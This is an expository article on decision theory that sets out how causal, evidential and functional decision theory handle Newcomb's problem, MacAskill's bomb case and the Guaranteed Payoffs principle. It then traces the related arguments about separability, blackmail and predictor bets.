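# The Bomb Case and the Guaranteed Payoffs Objection to Functional Decision Theory

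## Newcomb's problem and three theories of rational choice

According to functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function and choose the output that would be best, counting every place where something runs or models that function. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the two theories that academic philosophers mostly debate. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objected with a case in which an agent who follows FDT takes a box she knows contains a live bomb.

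MacAskill's case is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Much of the debate about the bomb case repeats earlier debate about Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice and put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicted she would take only box B. The predictor has been right 99% of the time. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has left and the contents of the boxes are fixed.

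All three theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. EDT recommends the act that, once you learn you have done it, gives you the highest expected utility. An agent who learns that she has taken one box should be 99% sure that the million is there, and an agent who learns that she has taken both should be 99% sure that it is not. With dollars standing in for utility, the sums are:

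- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends taking one box, and at these stakes it would do so with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

CDT recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Nothing the agent does now can cause the million to appear or vanish. Let p be her probability that box B is full. Whatever p is, it stays the same whether she imagines taking one box or two:

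- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p, and so CDT recommends taking both.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the difference between EDT and CDT in two formulas. EDT maximises E[U | D = d], the expected utility conditional on the decision D being d. CDT maximises E[U | do(D = d)], the expected utility when an outside intervention sets D to d. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. The intervention overrides the decision's usual causes and changes only what is causally downstream of the decision. The prediction is not downstream. It is correlated with the decision only because the agent's predisposition to take one box or two influences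 both, so under CDT the prediction does not change with the decision.

Agents who follow EDT nearly always leave with $1 million, and agents who follow CDT nearly always leave with $1,000. One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers usually answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that a rational person can only regret this and take the extra thousand.

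### The smoking lesion and the two calculators

The smoking lesion is the standard case against EDT, which might look like the better theory if Newcomb's problem were the only test. In this case, smoking does not cause cancer, but some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. Under standard EDT, she abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, while under CDT, she smokes because abstaining has no effect on whether she has it. Nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke.

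The two problems look alike, which is a difficulty for one-boxers. In each, a fact the agent cannot causally affect determines whether she gets the million, and she then chooses whether to take a sure thousand. Causal decision theorists conclude that one-boxing is the same mistake as giving up smoking for fear of having a lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an agent can consistently take one box and smoke. They argue that a CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to one-box if it took effect before the predictor made the forecast, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. But she would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, even if it took effect before any cancer spread, because she would give up the pleasure of smoking without protecting herself from anything. So even by CDT's standards, the two problems must differ in some way that matters for choice.

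On their account, the predictor differs from the lesion in having a model of the agent. They compare the agent and this model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are given 6288 + 1048, both will display 7336. Neither display causes the other, and the calculators may differ in design, but it would be silly to imagine one giving a different answer while the other still gave 7336 and both were working properly. They argue that an agent's decision is likewise the answer a function gives to a particular input. If the predictor has modelled that function well, its forecast is the same answer, worked out earlier and somewhere else.

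They call this relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies a calculator's display would write something different if the display were different. Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo. If a model is imperfect, the dependence is weaker but still exists, much as one calculator is still a good guide to the other when there is a small chance of a malfunction.

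A CDT agent imagines her act changing along with everything it causes, while an FDT agent imagines the output of her decision function changing along with everything that subjunctively depends on it. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast subjunctively depends on that output, so the FDT agent compares a 99% chance of a full box if she takes one box with a 99% chance of an empty one if she takes both. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as under EDT, so she takes one box. In the lesion problem, the cancer does not subjunctively depend on the output, so she gives it the same probability whether she imagines smoking or abstaining, and she smokes.

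Both halves of this contrast are disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lesion problem badly confused and keep it only for its history. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking could not correlate with the lesion. EDT also has a well-known reply, the "tickle defence": an agent who notices her own craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to that evidence. MacAskill disputes the other half. A predictor might rely only on the fact that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, without modelling anybody's reasoning, and he finds no sharp line between that predictor and one who simulates the agent in full at which the right choice could flip. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) makes a similar argument in defence of CDT. It sets out a series of problems that starts with a lesion affecting desire, passes through a lesion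 affecting the rule by which people decide and a prediction that is the same for every participant, and ends at Newcomb's problem. It then asks opponents of CDT to name the step at which they begin to disagree with CDT. These are serious difficulties for FDT as a general theory, but they have less bearing on the bomb, because the predictor in MacAskill's case simulates the agent, which is the situation that suits FDT best.

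### Transparent boxes

In Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what is in box B, and the appeal of one-boxing may depend on this ignorance. A variant makes both boxes transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if the forecast is that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. The forecast has to be about her response to seeing both boxes full. If it were just about what she will do, she could resolve to take only box B exactly when it is empty, and no forecast about her could come true.

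Suppose she looks in box B and sees the million. CDT recommends taking both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. EDT now agrees, because she can see the money and her choice no longer tells her anything about it. FDT still recommends taking only box B. When the FDT agent imagines taking both, she imagines her decision function responding to a full box with "take both". The predictor would have foreseen that response, so she would most likely be looking at an empty box. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds it odd that the agent knows the million is there and FDT treats this knowledge as irrelevant.

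Schwarz, who reviewed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, calls such advice insane. He points out that anyone looking at a full box does better by following CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people inclined to take both boxes hardly ever see a full one. Both observations are correct. Schwarz is considering how an agent should fare given what is in front of her, while Yudkowsky and Soares are considering how an agent of her kind should expect to fare before the predictor has done anything. The disagreement is easy to take lightly in this problem, because an agent who follows FDT's advice gives up only $1,000 and still receives a million. (Yudkowsky and Soares also note that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, where a traveller must pay her rescuer after the rescue, and where many people's intuitions favour paying.) MacAskill's bomb case keeps the visible contents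 and the reliable predictor, but an agent who follows FDT's advice there loses her life instead of $1,000.

### Policies, priors and updateless choice

FDT takes one box here because it evaluates policies by the prior, and both ideas recur throughout the debate about the bomb. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each situation the agent might observe. The prior is the set of probabilities before the prediction is made and before the agent observes anything. In the transparent problem she might observe a full box B or an empty one, and she has two acts in each case, so there are four policies. Their expected winnings by the prior are as follows.

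| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take B only | Take B only | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | $10,010 |

CDT and EDT agents follow the policy in the third row and can expect about $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues observe that either agent, given the chance beforehand, would bind herself to one-box on seeing the million, which would raise her expected payoff to $990,010. An FDT agent acts as she would have bound herself to act, even if she never had the chance to bind herself. She earns the money because she is already disposed to choose this way when the predictor examines her.

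Decision theorists call this way of choosing "updateless". An ordinary agent updates her probabilities on what she sees and then picks the best act by the updated probabilities. An updateless agent ranks whole policies by her prior probabilities and then does what the best policy prescribes for her situation. She uses her observation only to identify which part of the policy applies, not to reconsider which policy is best. MacDermott and colleagues show that this feature, rather than FDT's treatment of causes, accounts for one-boxing with transparent boxes, since a version of CDT that selected policies by the prior would also take one box. Selecting a policy is not enough by itself, because an agent who ranked policies after updating on the fact that box B is full would take both boxes.

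The name comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends following the policy with the highest expected utility by your prior, even after you observe that following it will leave you worse off. Wei Dai (2009) introduced UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which describes an agent as an algorithm that receives an input and considers what would follow, everywhere the algorithm runs, from returning one output rather than another. The agent never explicitly updates her probabilities on the input. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace UDT to two separate insights. The first is that an agent should choose between policies rather than acts. The second is that she should evaluate her options by imagining a change in the output of her algorithm, and so in every copy of it, whereas CDT would have her imagine a change in the movements of one body.

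FDT shares both insights and is a close relative of UDT. In the 2017 paper the FDT agent chooses an act for the situation she is in, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects policies, and that as far as they can tell this matters only in dilemmas with several agents. Dai's theory also moved from acts to policies. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where Dai published, illustrates why. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and asks her to choose between $10 and $20, but pays nothing unless her choice matches what a simulation of her would have chosen had the coin landed the other way. An agent who picks each act separately may settle on $10 because she expects her counterpart to do so, whereas one who picks a whole policy always gets $20. The theories still differ in how they work out what would follow from a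 given output. FDT intervenes on a graph of dependences, as CDT does, while UDT conditions on the output, more like EDT. This difference has little effect on the bomb case, and people on both sides of that debate often speak of FDT and UDT interchangeably.

FDT still lacks an agreed account of its counterfactuals, which describe how the rest of the world would differ if a mathematical function gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. MacAskill criticizes it separately, but he intends the bomb objection to hold whatever account is adopted, since he grants for the sake of argument that if the agent's algorithm had given a different output, the predictor's simulation would have given it too.

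## The bomb case and what each theory says about it

MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong on 13 September 2019. His first objection to FDT is a case he calls Bomb.

An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it, she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but she has to pay $100 to take it. A predictor, now long dead, forecast her choice by running a simulation of her. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the forecast was that she would take Right, and put nothing in Left if the forecast was that she would take Left. The predictor's failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. The predictor also left her a note saying that the forecast was Right and that Left therefore contains a bomb. The agent is the only person left in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows that she will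 never meet another agent or face another situation in which someone has predicted her actions.

The predictor puts the bomb in Left if it forecasts that the agent will take *Right*, so almost everyone who sees a bomb will pay $100 to take Right and leave unharmed. This rule is easy to reverse, and *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), which defends a version of FDT, does so at one point. If the bomb followed a forecast of Left, FDT would recommend Right and the objection would not arise.

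### What the details rule out

Most of the details remove ordinary reasons for taking Left. In everyday life, someone who accepts a loss to keep to a policy may earn a reputation that helps her later, but the last person in the universe has nobody to impress or deter. Nobody will predict her actions again, so she gains nothing by keeping a habit of taking Left. Her choice can't reward, punish or persuade the predictor, who is dead.

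The open boxes and the note remove her uncertainty about what is in Left, although people still argue about what the simulation saw and whether the note is informative. Her happy life gives her a reason to want to survive.

Other details ensure that FDT recommends Left. The predictor ran a simulation, so the forecast subjunctively depends on the agent's decision function. If the predictor had gone by her nationality instead, FDT would treat the forecast as a mere correlation and recommend paying. The fee is also needed, because if Right were free, an FDT agent would take it to avoid even a tiny risk of burning. The last person in the universe might have no use for $100, however. In the version of the case in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026), Right instead holds a glitter bomb that would take her hours to clean up. The failure rate must be above zero, since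 an infallible predictor would never put a bomb in front of someone who was going to take Left.

### How each theory reaches its verdict

As in Newcomb's problem, the three theories differ in the probabilities they use. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* writes FDT's probability as P(S † A), the probability that a state of the world S would have if the agent's algorithm output A in this situation. Only two states matter here, a bomb in Left and no bomb in Left. Let V be the dollar value the agent places on avoiding death by burning.

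She can see the bomb, so her probability that Left contains one is 1. Under CDT, that probability stays at 1 when she imagines taking Left, because nothing she does now can remove the bomb. She would lose V by taking Left and $100 by taking Right, so she takes Right.

If the boxes were closed, an EDT agent would take Left and save the $100, because taking Left would be overwhelming evidence that the predictor had forecast Left and put no bomb there. But the boxes are open, so she already knows about the bomb. Its probability is 1 given either choice, and she takes Right for the same reason as the CDT agent.

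Under FDT, she considers what would happen if her algorithm output "Left" on seeing the bomb. The predictor's simulation ran the same algorithm, so it would also have output "Left". Barring an error, the predictor would then have left the box empty, and she could take it for free. If her algorithm output "Right", the simulation would have done the same, there would be a bomb in Left, and she would pay $100. Seeing the bomb doesn't change these probabilities, because she uses it only to identify the situation she is choosing for.

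| Theory | Probability of a bomb if she takes Left | Expected cost of Left | Expected cost of Right | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1 | V | $100 | Right |
| EDT | 1 | V | $100 | Right |
| FDT | 10⁻²⁴ | V × 10⁻²⁴ | Just under $100 | Left |

Under FDT, the expected cost of Right is just under $100, because the predictor would very occasionally leave Left empty by mistake, and she could then take Left for free. FDT recommends Left as long as V, the dollar value she places on avoiding this death, is below about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the annual output of the world economy. If V is $10 billion, the risk of death adds a hundred-trillionth of a dollar to the expected cost of Left.

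### Is this worse than the odd verdicts of CDT and EDT?

MacAskill considers this recommendation much more implausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT largely by pointing to cases in which its rivals do badly. A CDT agent usually leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 instead of $1 million, and an EDT agent needlessly gives up smoking. But neither agent is certain of the outcome when she chooses, whereas the FDT agent in the bomb case knows exactly what each box will bring her and takes the far worse one. MacAskill concludes that neither judgments about cases nor comparisons of utility give us much reason to adopt FDT. He also uses the case to show that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain of the outcomes should choose the best one.

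The comparison relies on an intuition that some readers don't share. One commenter under MacAskill's post said their intuition favoured taking the bomb. Another argued that people are bad at thinking about tiny chances of terrible outcomes, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The theories would still disagree, since an FDT agent would knowingly pay $1,000 when she could have paid $100, but her choice would look strange rather than horrifying. So some of the case's persuasive force comes from the prospect of burning to death.

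### Paying a blackmailer $1

Schwarz had published a similar objection nine months earlier, in December 2018. In his example, an agent has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet in return for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting how people will react. The agent is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not signal anything to other blackmailers.

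Schwarz thinks the blackmail victim should obviously pay. Under FDT, she should refuse, because the blackmailer would probably have left her alone if she were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz finds this irrelevant, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

The reasoning is the same as in the bomb case, with ruin in place of the bomb and $1 in place of the $100 fee. Suppose ruin would cost her $1 million and the blackmailer misjudges people at a rate e. Before the blackmailer makes a prediction, someone who would refuse can expect to lose e × $1,000,000, and someone who would pay can expect to lose (1 − e) × $1. Refusing is the better policy if e is below about one in a million. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, a reply defending FDT, uses an error rate of one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) and concludes that an almost certain loss of $1 is much worse than such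 a small chance of losing $1 million.

In October 2022 a commenter told Schwarz that he had misdescribed FDT, because an FDT agent will pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer is fallible. Schwarz agreed that FDT's recommendation depends on the error rate. His objection only requires that some possible blackmailer is reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing, and the calculation above shows that such a blackmailer is possible.

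Schwarz doesn't regard the case as a proof. He says that he and FDT's authors each find the other's verdict irrational, and that neither side can establish its own from neutral premises. Blackmail is also a relatively favorable case for FDT, because many people who have never heard of the theory think one shouldn't give in to blackmailers. MacAskill's case offers less intuitive support, since the predictor isn't trying to get anything out of the agent. *Pragmatic FDT* compares the predictor to an extortionist who attacks only those likely to pay, but the comparison works only with the added assumption that the extortionist loses something when a victim refuses.

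### Cutting off a leg after thirty years

In the bomb case, an FDT agent is harmed only if the predictor makes an extraordinarily rare mistake. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 post by the writer of the blog Bentham's Bulldog, presents a case without this feature.

Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor that is 99.9% accurate simulates the agent to find out whether she would painfully cut off her own leg thirty years after waking. It wakes her if it predicts that she will, and otherwise leaves her asleep. Waking up is very good for her. She wakes, and thirty years later she has to decide whether to cut off her leg.

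Under CDT and EDT, she should keep the leg, since she is certainly awake already. Under FDT, she should cut it off. Let W be the value of waking and L the cost of losing the leg. Before the prediction, her expected payoff is 0.999 × (W − L) if she is disposed to cut off the leg and 0.001 × W if she is disposed to keep it. Cutting has the higher expected payoff unless L is almost as large as W.

In the leg case, the agent can't say that people like her almost never end up in this position. Nearly everyone who wakes will cut off a leg, and the predictor has made no mistake about them, so following FDT routinely harms the agent. But she has already had thirty years of life that she would probably have missed if she had been disposed to keep the leg, and she could be said to lose the leg in exchange for those years. The agent who burns in the bomb case has received nothing in return.

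Bentham's Bulldog says both agents harm themselves "for no benefit", and reports that defenders of FDT find the phrase unfairly loaded. They say there is a benefit, because an agent is better off with a decision algorithm disposed to make this choice. Bentham's Bulldog replies that, by the time she acts, she has no uncertainty about the world and knows that the act will bring her nothing.

The phrase accurately describes what the act will bring about in both cases. But it assumes that only future benefits can count in favour of an act, which defenders of FDT deny. Their complaint is stronger in the leg case, where the agent has probably already benefited from her disposition. In the bomb case, the only benefit the agent can cite is the $100 she would have saved if the predictor had been right about her.

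### The debate from 2018 to 2026

MacAskill wrote his post after Carl Shulman suggested a quick attempt to understand why many people in the rationality community centred on LessWrong took FDT seriously when academic decision theorists did not. He apologised that the post was sloppier than a philosophy paper and said he was not much of a decision theorist. Schwarz's objection came out of a referee report. Both critics made their case in blog posts, and most of the replies have also been blog posts.

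FDT reached an academic journal in May 2020 with Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which presents new counterexamples to CDT and EDT and argues that FDT handles both sets. The bomb case remained a standard objection to FDT. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) addresses it first in its reply to MacAskill, and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) treats it as a leading example of FDT's allegedly implausible recommendations.

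The argument resumed in the summer of 2026, when Bentham's Bulldog wrote that no academic decision theorists accept FDT, after first counting Levinstein as an exception and then learning that he doesn't accept it either. *Pragmatic FDT* appeared a few days later, and its author, who has published academic work on decision theory, volunteered to be counted as a supporter. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* followed in July. It describes the debate as an impasse in which neither side is willing to give up its intuitions, and suggests that the two camps keep disagreeing because they are trying to do different things.

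## The principle that one should never choose a certainly worse outcome

The horror of burning to death would be a weak objection on its own, so MacAskill also appeals to a general principle, Guaranteed Payoffs. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* states that when an agent is certain which state of nature she is in and what utility each act has, she should choose the act with the highest utility. MacAskill regards this as one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory, and he thinks any form of FDT will violate it.

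In symbols, let P be the agent's probabilities at the moment of choice, and let u(a, s) be the utility of act a in state s. The principle is then:

- If P(s\*) = 1 for some state s\*, and the agent knows u(a, s\*) for every available act a, she should choose an act for which u(a, s\*) is highest.

In the bomb case, s\* is the state in which Left contains a bomb. If we measure utility in dollars, u(Left, s\*) = −V and u(Right, s\*) = −$100, where V is again the value of avoiding this death. She should take Right if V is more than $100. The predictor's error rate does not affect the comparison.

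### Choice under certainty

Textbooks usually separate choice under certainty from choice under risk, where the agent knows only how probable each outcome is. Expected utility is a method for choosing under risk that weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and sums the results. When one state s\* has probability 1, the sum reduces to u(a, s\*), and maximising expected utility means picking the act with the best outcome.

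CDT and EDT both work this way. Under FDT the sum doesn't shrink, because the agent still gives the bomb she can see a probability of 10⁻²⁴ when she evaluates taking Left. Critics object mainly to this step. They argue that probabilities help an agent deal with what she doesn't know, and she already knows the bomb is there.

Guaranteed Payoffs is also the simplest case of dominance reasoning. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some, and in Guaranteed Payoffs only one state is left. Dominance reasoning can go wrong when the act influences the state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass.

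Decision theorists therefore apply dominance only to states that don't depend on the act, and they disagree about which kind of dependence matters. A defender of FDT can compare the bomb to the exam result, since the bomb's presence subjunctively depends on the agent's decision. But the student doesn't yet know his result. If he already had a pass certificate and cared only about passing, nobody would advise him to study. Critics of FDT can say the same about an agent who already sees the bomb.

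The simplest argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem relies on a stronger principle, which Schwarz calls Could-Have-Done-Better. On this principle, an agent should not choose an act if she knows it would leave her worse off than some identifiable alternative. In Newcomb's problem, she may not know what is in box B, but she knows that taking both boxes would bring her $1,000 more than taking only box B. The alternative must be identifiable because people often know that they are passing up something better without knowing which option it is. Suppose someone can take either $40 or one of two sealed envelopes, one holding $100 and the other empty. If she takes the $40, she knows that one of the envelopes would have been better, but she can't tell which.

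One-boxers have to reject Could-Have-Done-Better, but they can accept Guaranteed Payoffs, which doesn't apply to the original Newcomb's problem because the agent is uncertain what box B contains. So MacAskill needs only a weak premise, which many opponents of CDT already accept.

Schwarz also describes a subtler argument for two-boxing. A friend who has looked inside box B would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw there, and it seems wise to follow a better-informed friend's advice. A one-boxer can reply that she must act on her own information, not her friend's. This reply is not available in the bomb case, because the agent has looked in the box herself.

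### Deriving the principle from separability

Guaranteed Payoffs follows from two premises:

- **Separability.** What an agent should choose at a given point depends only on what is still open to her. She should choose as she would in a new problem that began at that point, with the same outcomes and probabilities ahead of her.
- **More is better.** In a new problem where the outcome of each act is certain, she should choose the act with the highest utility.

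Once the agent sees the bomb in Left, her only possible outcomes are burning and paying $100. Separability requires her to choose as if someone had just offered her these two outcomes and no predictor had ever existed. The other premise then implies that she should pay. The same reasoning applies whenever an agent is certain of the state and the payoffs, so the two premises together entail the principle.

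FDT rejects only separability. An FDT agent would pay $100 to avoid burning if no predictor were involved. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends updateless theories, makes this point in the comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. CDT and EDT treat the bomb case as the same problem as a simple choice between a very bad outcome and a much less bad one, while FDT treats the two as radically different.

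The name "separability" comes from a debate about choice over time that predates FDT. The philosopher Edward McClennen used it in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) for the requirement that an agent choose at each point in a decision tree as she would if the tree began there. In a 1988 argument for expected utility theory, the economist Peter Hammond had combined a similar requirement with the premise that only consequences matter. If two trees offer the same possible consequences, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both, even if the trees have different structures. The forum summary *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* notes that anything that ought to affect the decision, even regret or the way the agent decides, must count as part of the consequences.

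Separability is attractive partly because it seems to follow from judging acts by their results. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* defines consequentialism as the assumption that a person evaluates an act solely by its possible consequences, and an act can have no consequences on a branch of the tree that is already closed. Separability also explains why people shouldn't sit through a bad film just because they have paid for the ticket, and it lets an agent plan a long series of choices by starting with the last one and working backwards. The FDT agent in the bomb case seems to ignore all this when she gives up her life for a possibility she can see did not come about.

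### Machina's argument against separability

The economist Mark Machina rejected separability for reasons that had nothing to do with predictors. He was defending people whose choices between gambles don't fit expected utility theory. The best-known example is the Allais paradox, which involves a draw from 100 tickets:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
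| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer B to A and C to D. Under expected utility theory, holding both preferences is a mistake. Tickets 1–89 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so only the other eleven tickets should matter. On those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

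Critics argue that these preferences lead to trouble over time. Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, adapts an example of Machina's in which an agent, Frieda, prefers C to D before the draw. Frieda then learns that the winning ticket is one of the last eleven, so she can now have $1 million for certain or a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. If she considers only the options still open to her, she takes the certain million and ends up following D, the plan she liked less. Before the draw, she would have paid to bind herself to C.

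Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replied that this argument begs the question. Frieda drops her plan only if she ignores the 89% risk of getting nothing that she has just faced. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes his complaint that such arguments rely on a dynamic version of the separability that people like Frieda reject. If she evaluates gambles as a whole before the draw, she can keep doing so afterwards and stick to C. Machina wrote that, for such an agent, a risk that did not materialise is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it can still matter to her choice.

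He illustrated this with a parent who has one treat and two children. *Fairness, risk preferences and independence* describes the parent as strictly preferring a coin toss to giving the treat to either child outright. Suppose the coin favours the daughter. If only the outcomes still possible matter, the parent again faces a choice between giving her the treat and tossing a coin, and should toss again, and so on forever. Most parents would give her the treat and tell the son that he has had his chance. Bradley and Stefansson (2025), in *Fairness, ambiguity and dynamic consistency*, discuss such cases and suggest that people may reasonably care about the chances themselves, not just about who gets what.

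A defender of separability can reply that winning a treat in a fair draw is a different outcome from just being given it. If the outcomes include fairness, the parent no longer faces the same choice after the toss. This reply is harder to use against Frieda because, as Thoma points out, an agent could have these preferences while caring only about money. It also doesn't help an FDT agent who sees a bomb, because nothing in the case suggests that she values keeping to her policy for its own sake. If she valued that more than her life, taking Left would have the highest utility, and Guaranteed Payoffs would require her to take it.

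Machina showed that separability is a substantial assumption and that a coherent agent can do without it. But his argument doesn't justify taking the bomb. Suppose Frieda could choose, after the draw, between a certain $1 million and a certain $2 million. Taking the smaller sum would also make her original gamble worse, because the gamble would pay less on the last eleven tickets and the same on the others. So someone who evaluates whole gambles and prefers more money to less will obey Guaranteed Payoffs in ordinary cases, even if she rejects separability.

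This holds because the chance of drawing one of those tickets doesn't depend on what Frieda would do afterwards. But in the bomb case, the chance of seeing a bomb depends almost entirely on what the agent would do if she saw one. Defenders of FDT therefore have to argue, as Machina never did, that an agent should take account of how her disposition affected her chance of being in this situation.

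### A bet that requires paying up

A comment under MacAskill's post describes a bet that provides such an argument. The commenter, Vaniver, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*. An agent calls a fair coin toss against a good predictor. If she is right, she can demand $2, and if she is wrong, she can either pay $1 or back out. The predictor pays her the $2 only if it forecasts that she would have paid if she had lost. The bet doesn't otherwise affect her life. She calls heads, and the coin lands tails.

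She knows that paying will cost her $1 and that backing out will cost her nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should back out. But if she is someone who backs out, a reliable predictor won't pay her when she wins. If the predictor never makes mistakes, the expected winnings before the toss are:

- Those who would pay: ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = +$0.50
- Those who would refuse: ½ × $0 − ½ × $0 = $0

Paying is the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect, as long as its error rate e is below 25%. Someone who would pay can expect to win $0.50 − e × $1, and someone who would refuse can expect to win e × $1, because the predictor sometimes pays her by mistake.

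FDT's advice looks more sensible in the bet than in the bomb case, perhaps because the agent loses only a dollar. Another possible reason is that she agreed to the bet, so a reader may think she should pay simply because people ought to pay their debts. The benefit of being willing to pay may also be easier to see, since half of the agents who are willing to pay collect $2.

A defender of Guaranteed Payoffs can accept all the arithmetic, including its implication that the agent should want to be someone who pays and that, before the toss, she should sign a binding agreement to pay if offered one. But the arithmetic doesn't show that paying will do her any good once the coin has landed tails. MacAskill holds that an act can be irrational even when it comes from a disposition that is rational to have.

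Still, following the principle can be a disadvantage, and other commenters gave examples that don't involve gambling. A government that always does what is best in its current situation won't retaliate after a nuclear strike has destroyed its country, so it can't deter a strike by threatening to retaliate. A suspect who wants her silence to reveal nothing when she is guilty must also stay silent when she is innocent, even though declaring her innocence would then serve her better. The traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker also violates the principle if she pays her rescuer. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) quotes McClennen's view that rationality should be "a positive capacity, not a liability", and in all these cases the principle looks more like a liability.

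### A cookie and a certain death

*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of FDT, argues that anyone who keeps Guaranteed Payoffs has to give up something else that seems just as obvious. Its version of the principle, Causal/Evidential Dominance, tells an agent to prefer the better of two outcomes when each is certain to follow from its act, both causally and on her evidence. The other two principles are:

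- **Statewise Dominance.** If she would prefer one act whichever of several states she learned was the true one, and her choice has no causal influence on the state, she should prefer that act before learning anything.
- **The Guarantee Principle**, which comes from the philosopher Jack Spencer. If one act forces her to accept some outcome, and another leaves her able to secure a better one later, she should prefer the act that leaves the better outcome within reach.

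Given two technical assumptions about preferences, no decision theory can satisfy all three principles. CDT violates the Guarantee Principle, EDT violates Statewise Dominance, and FDT violates Causal/Evidential Dominance.

The argument against CDT uses a game with three boxes. Box 3 contains a cookie. Of Boxes 1 and 2, one contains many years of bliss and the other a year of torment followed by death. If the predictor forecast that the agent would take Box 1 or Box 2, it put the torment in the box it expected her to take. If it forecast Box 3, it tossed a coin to decide which box got the torment. The agent prefers an even chance of bliss or torment to a cookie. A CDT agent always thinks that one of the first two boxes has at least an even chance of containing the bliss, so she never takes the cookie, and she almost always gets the torment.

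Now suppose that before the forecast she can choose between playing this game in one room and burning to death in another. She would rather burn than face the year of torment. A CDT agent who foresees how she would play therefore chooses to burn, although she could have entered the game room and taken the cookie. She burns every time, whereas an FDT agent in the bomb case almost never does.

EDT avoids this result, so one-boxers can accept Guaranteed Payoffs, as critics of FDT point out. But an EDT agent may pay to avoid free information. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box only while she doesn't know what is in box B, and would take both if she were told the forecast. If she expects the predictor to foresee this, she will pay almost $999,000 to stop someone from telling her, though she could listen for free and still take one box if she didn't follow EDT.

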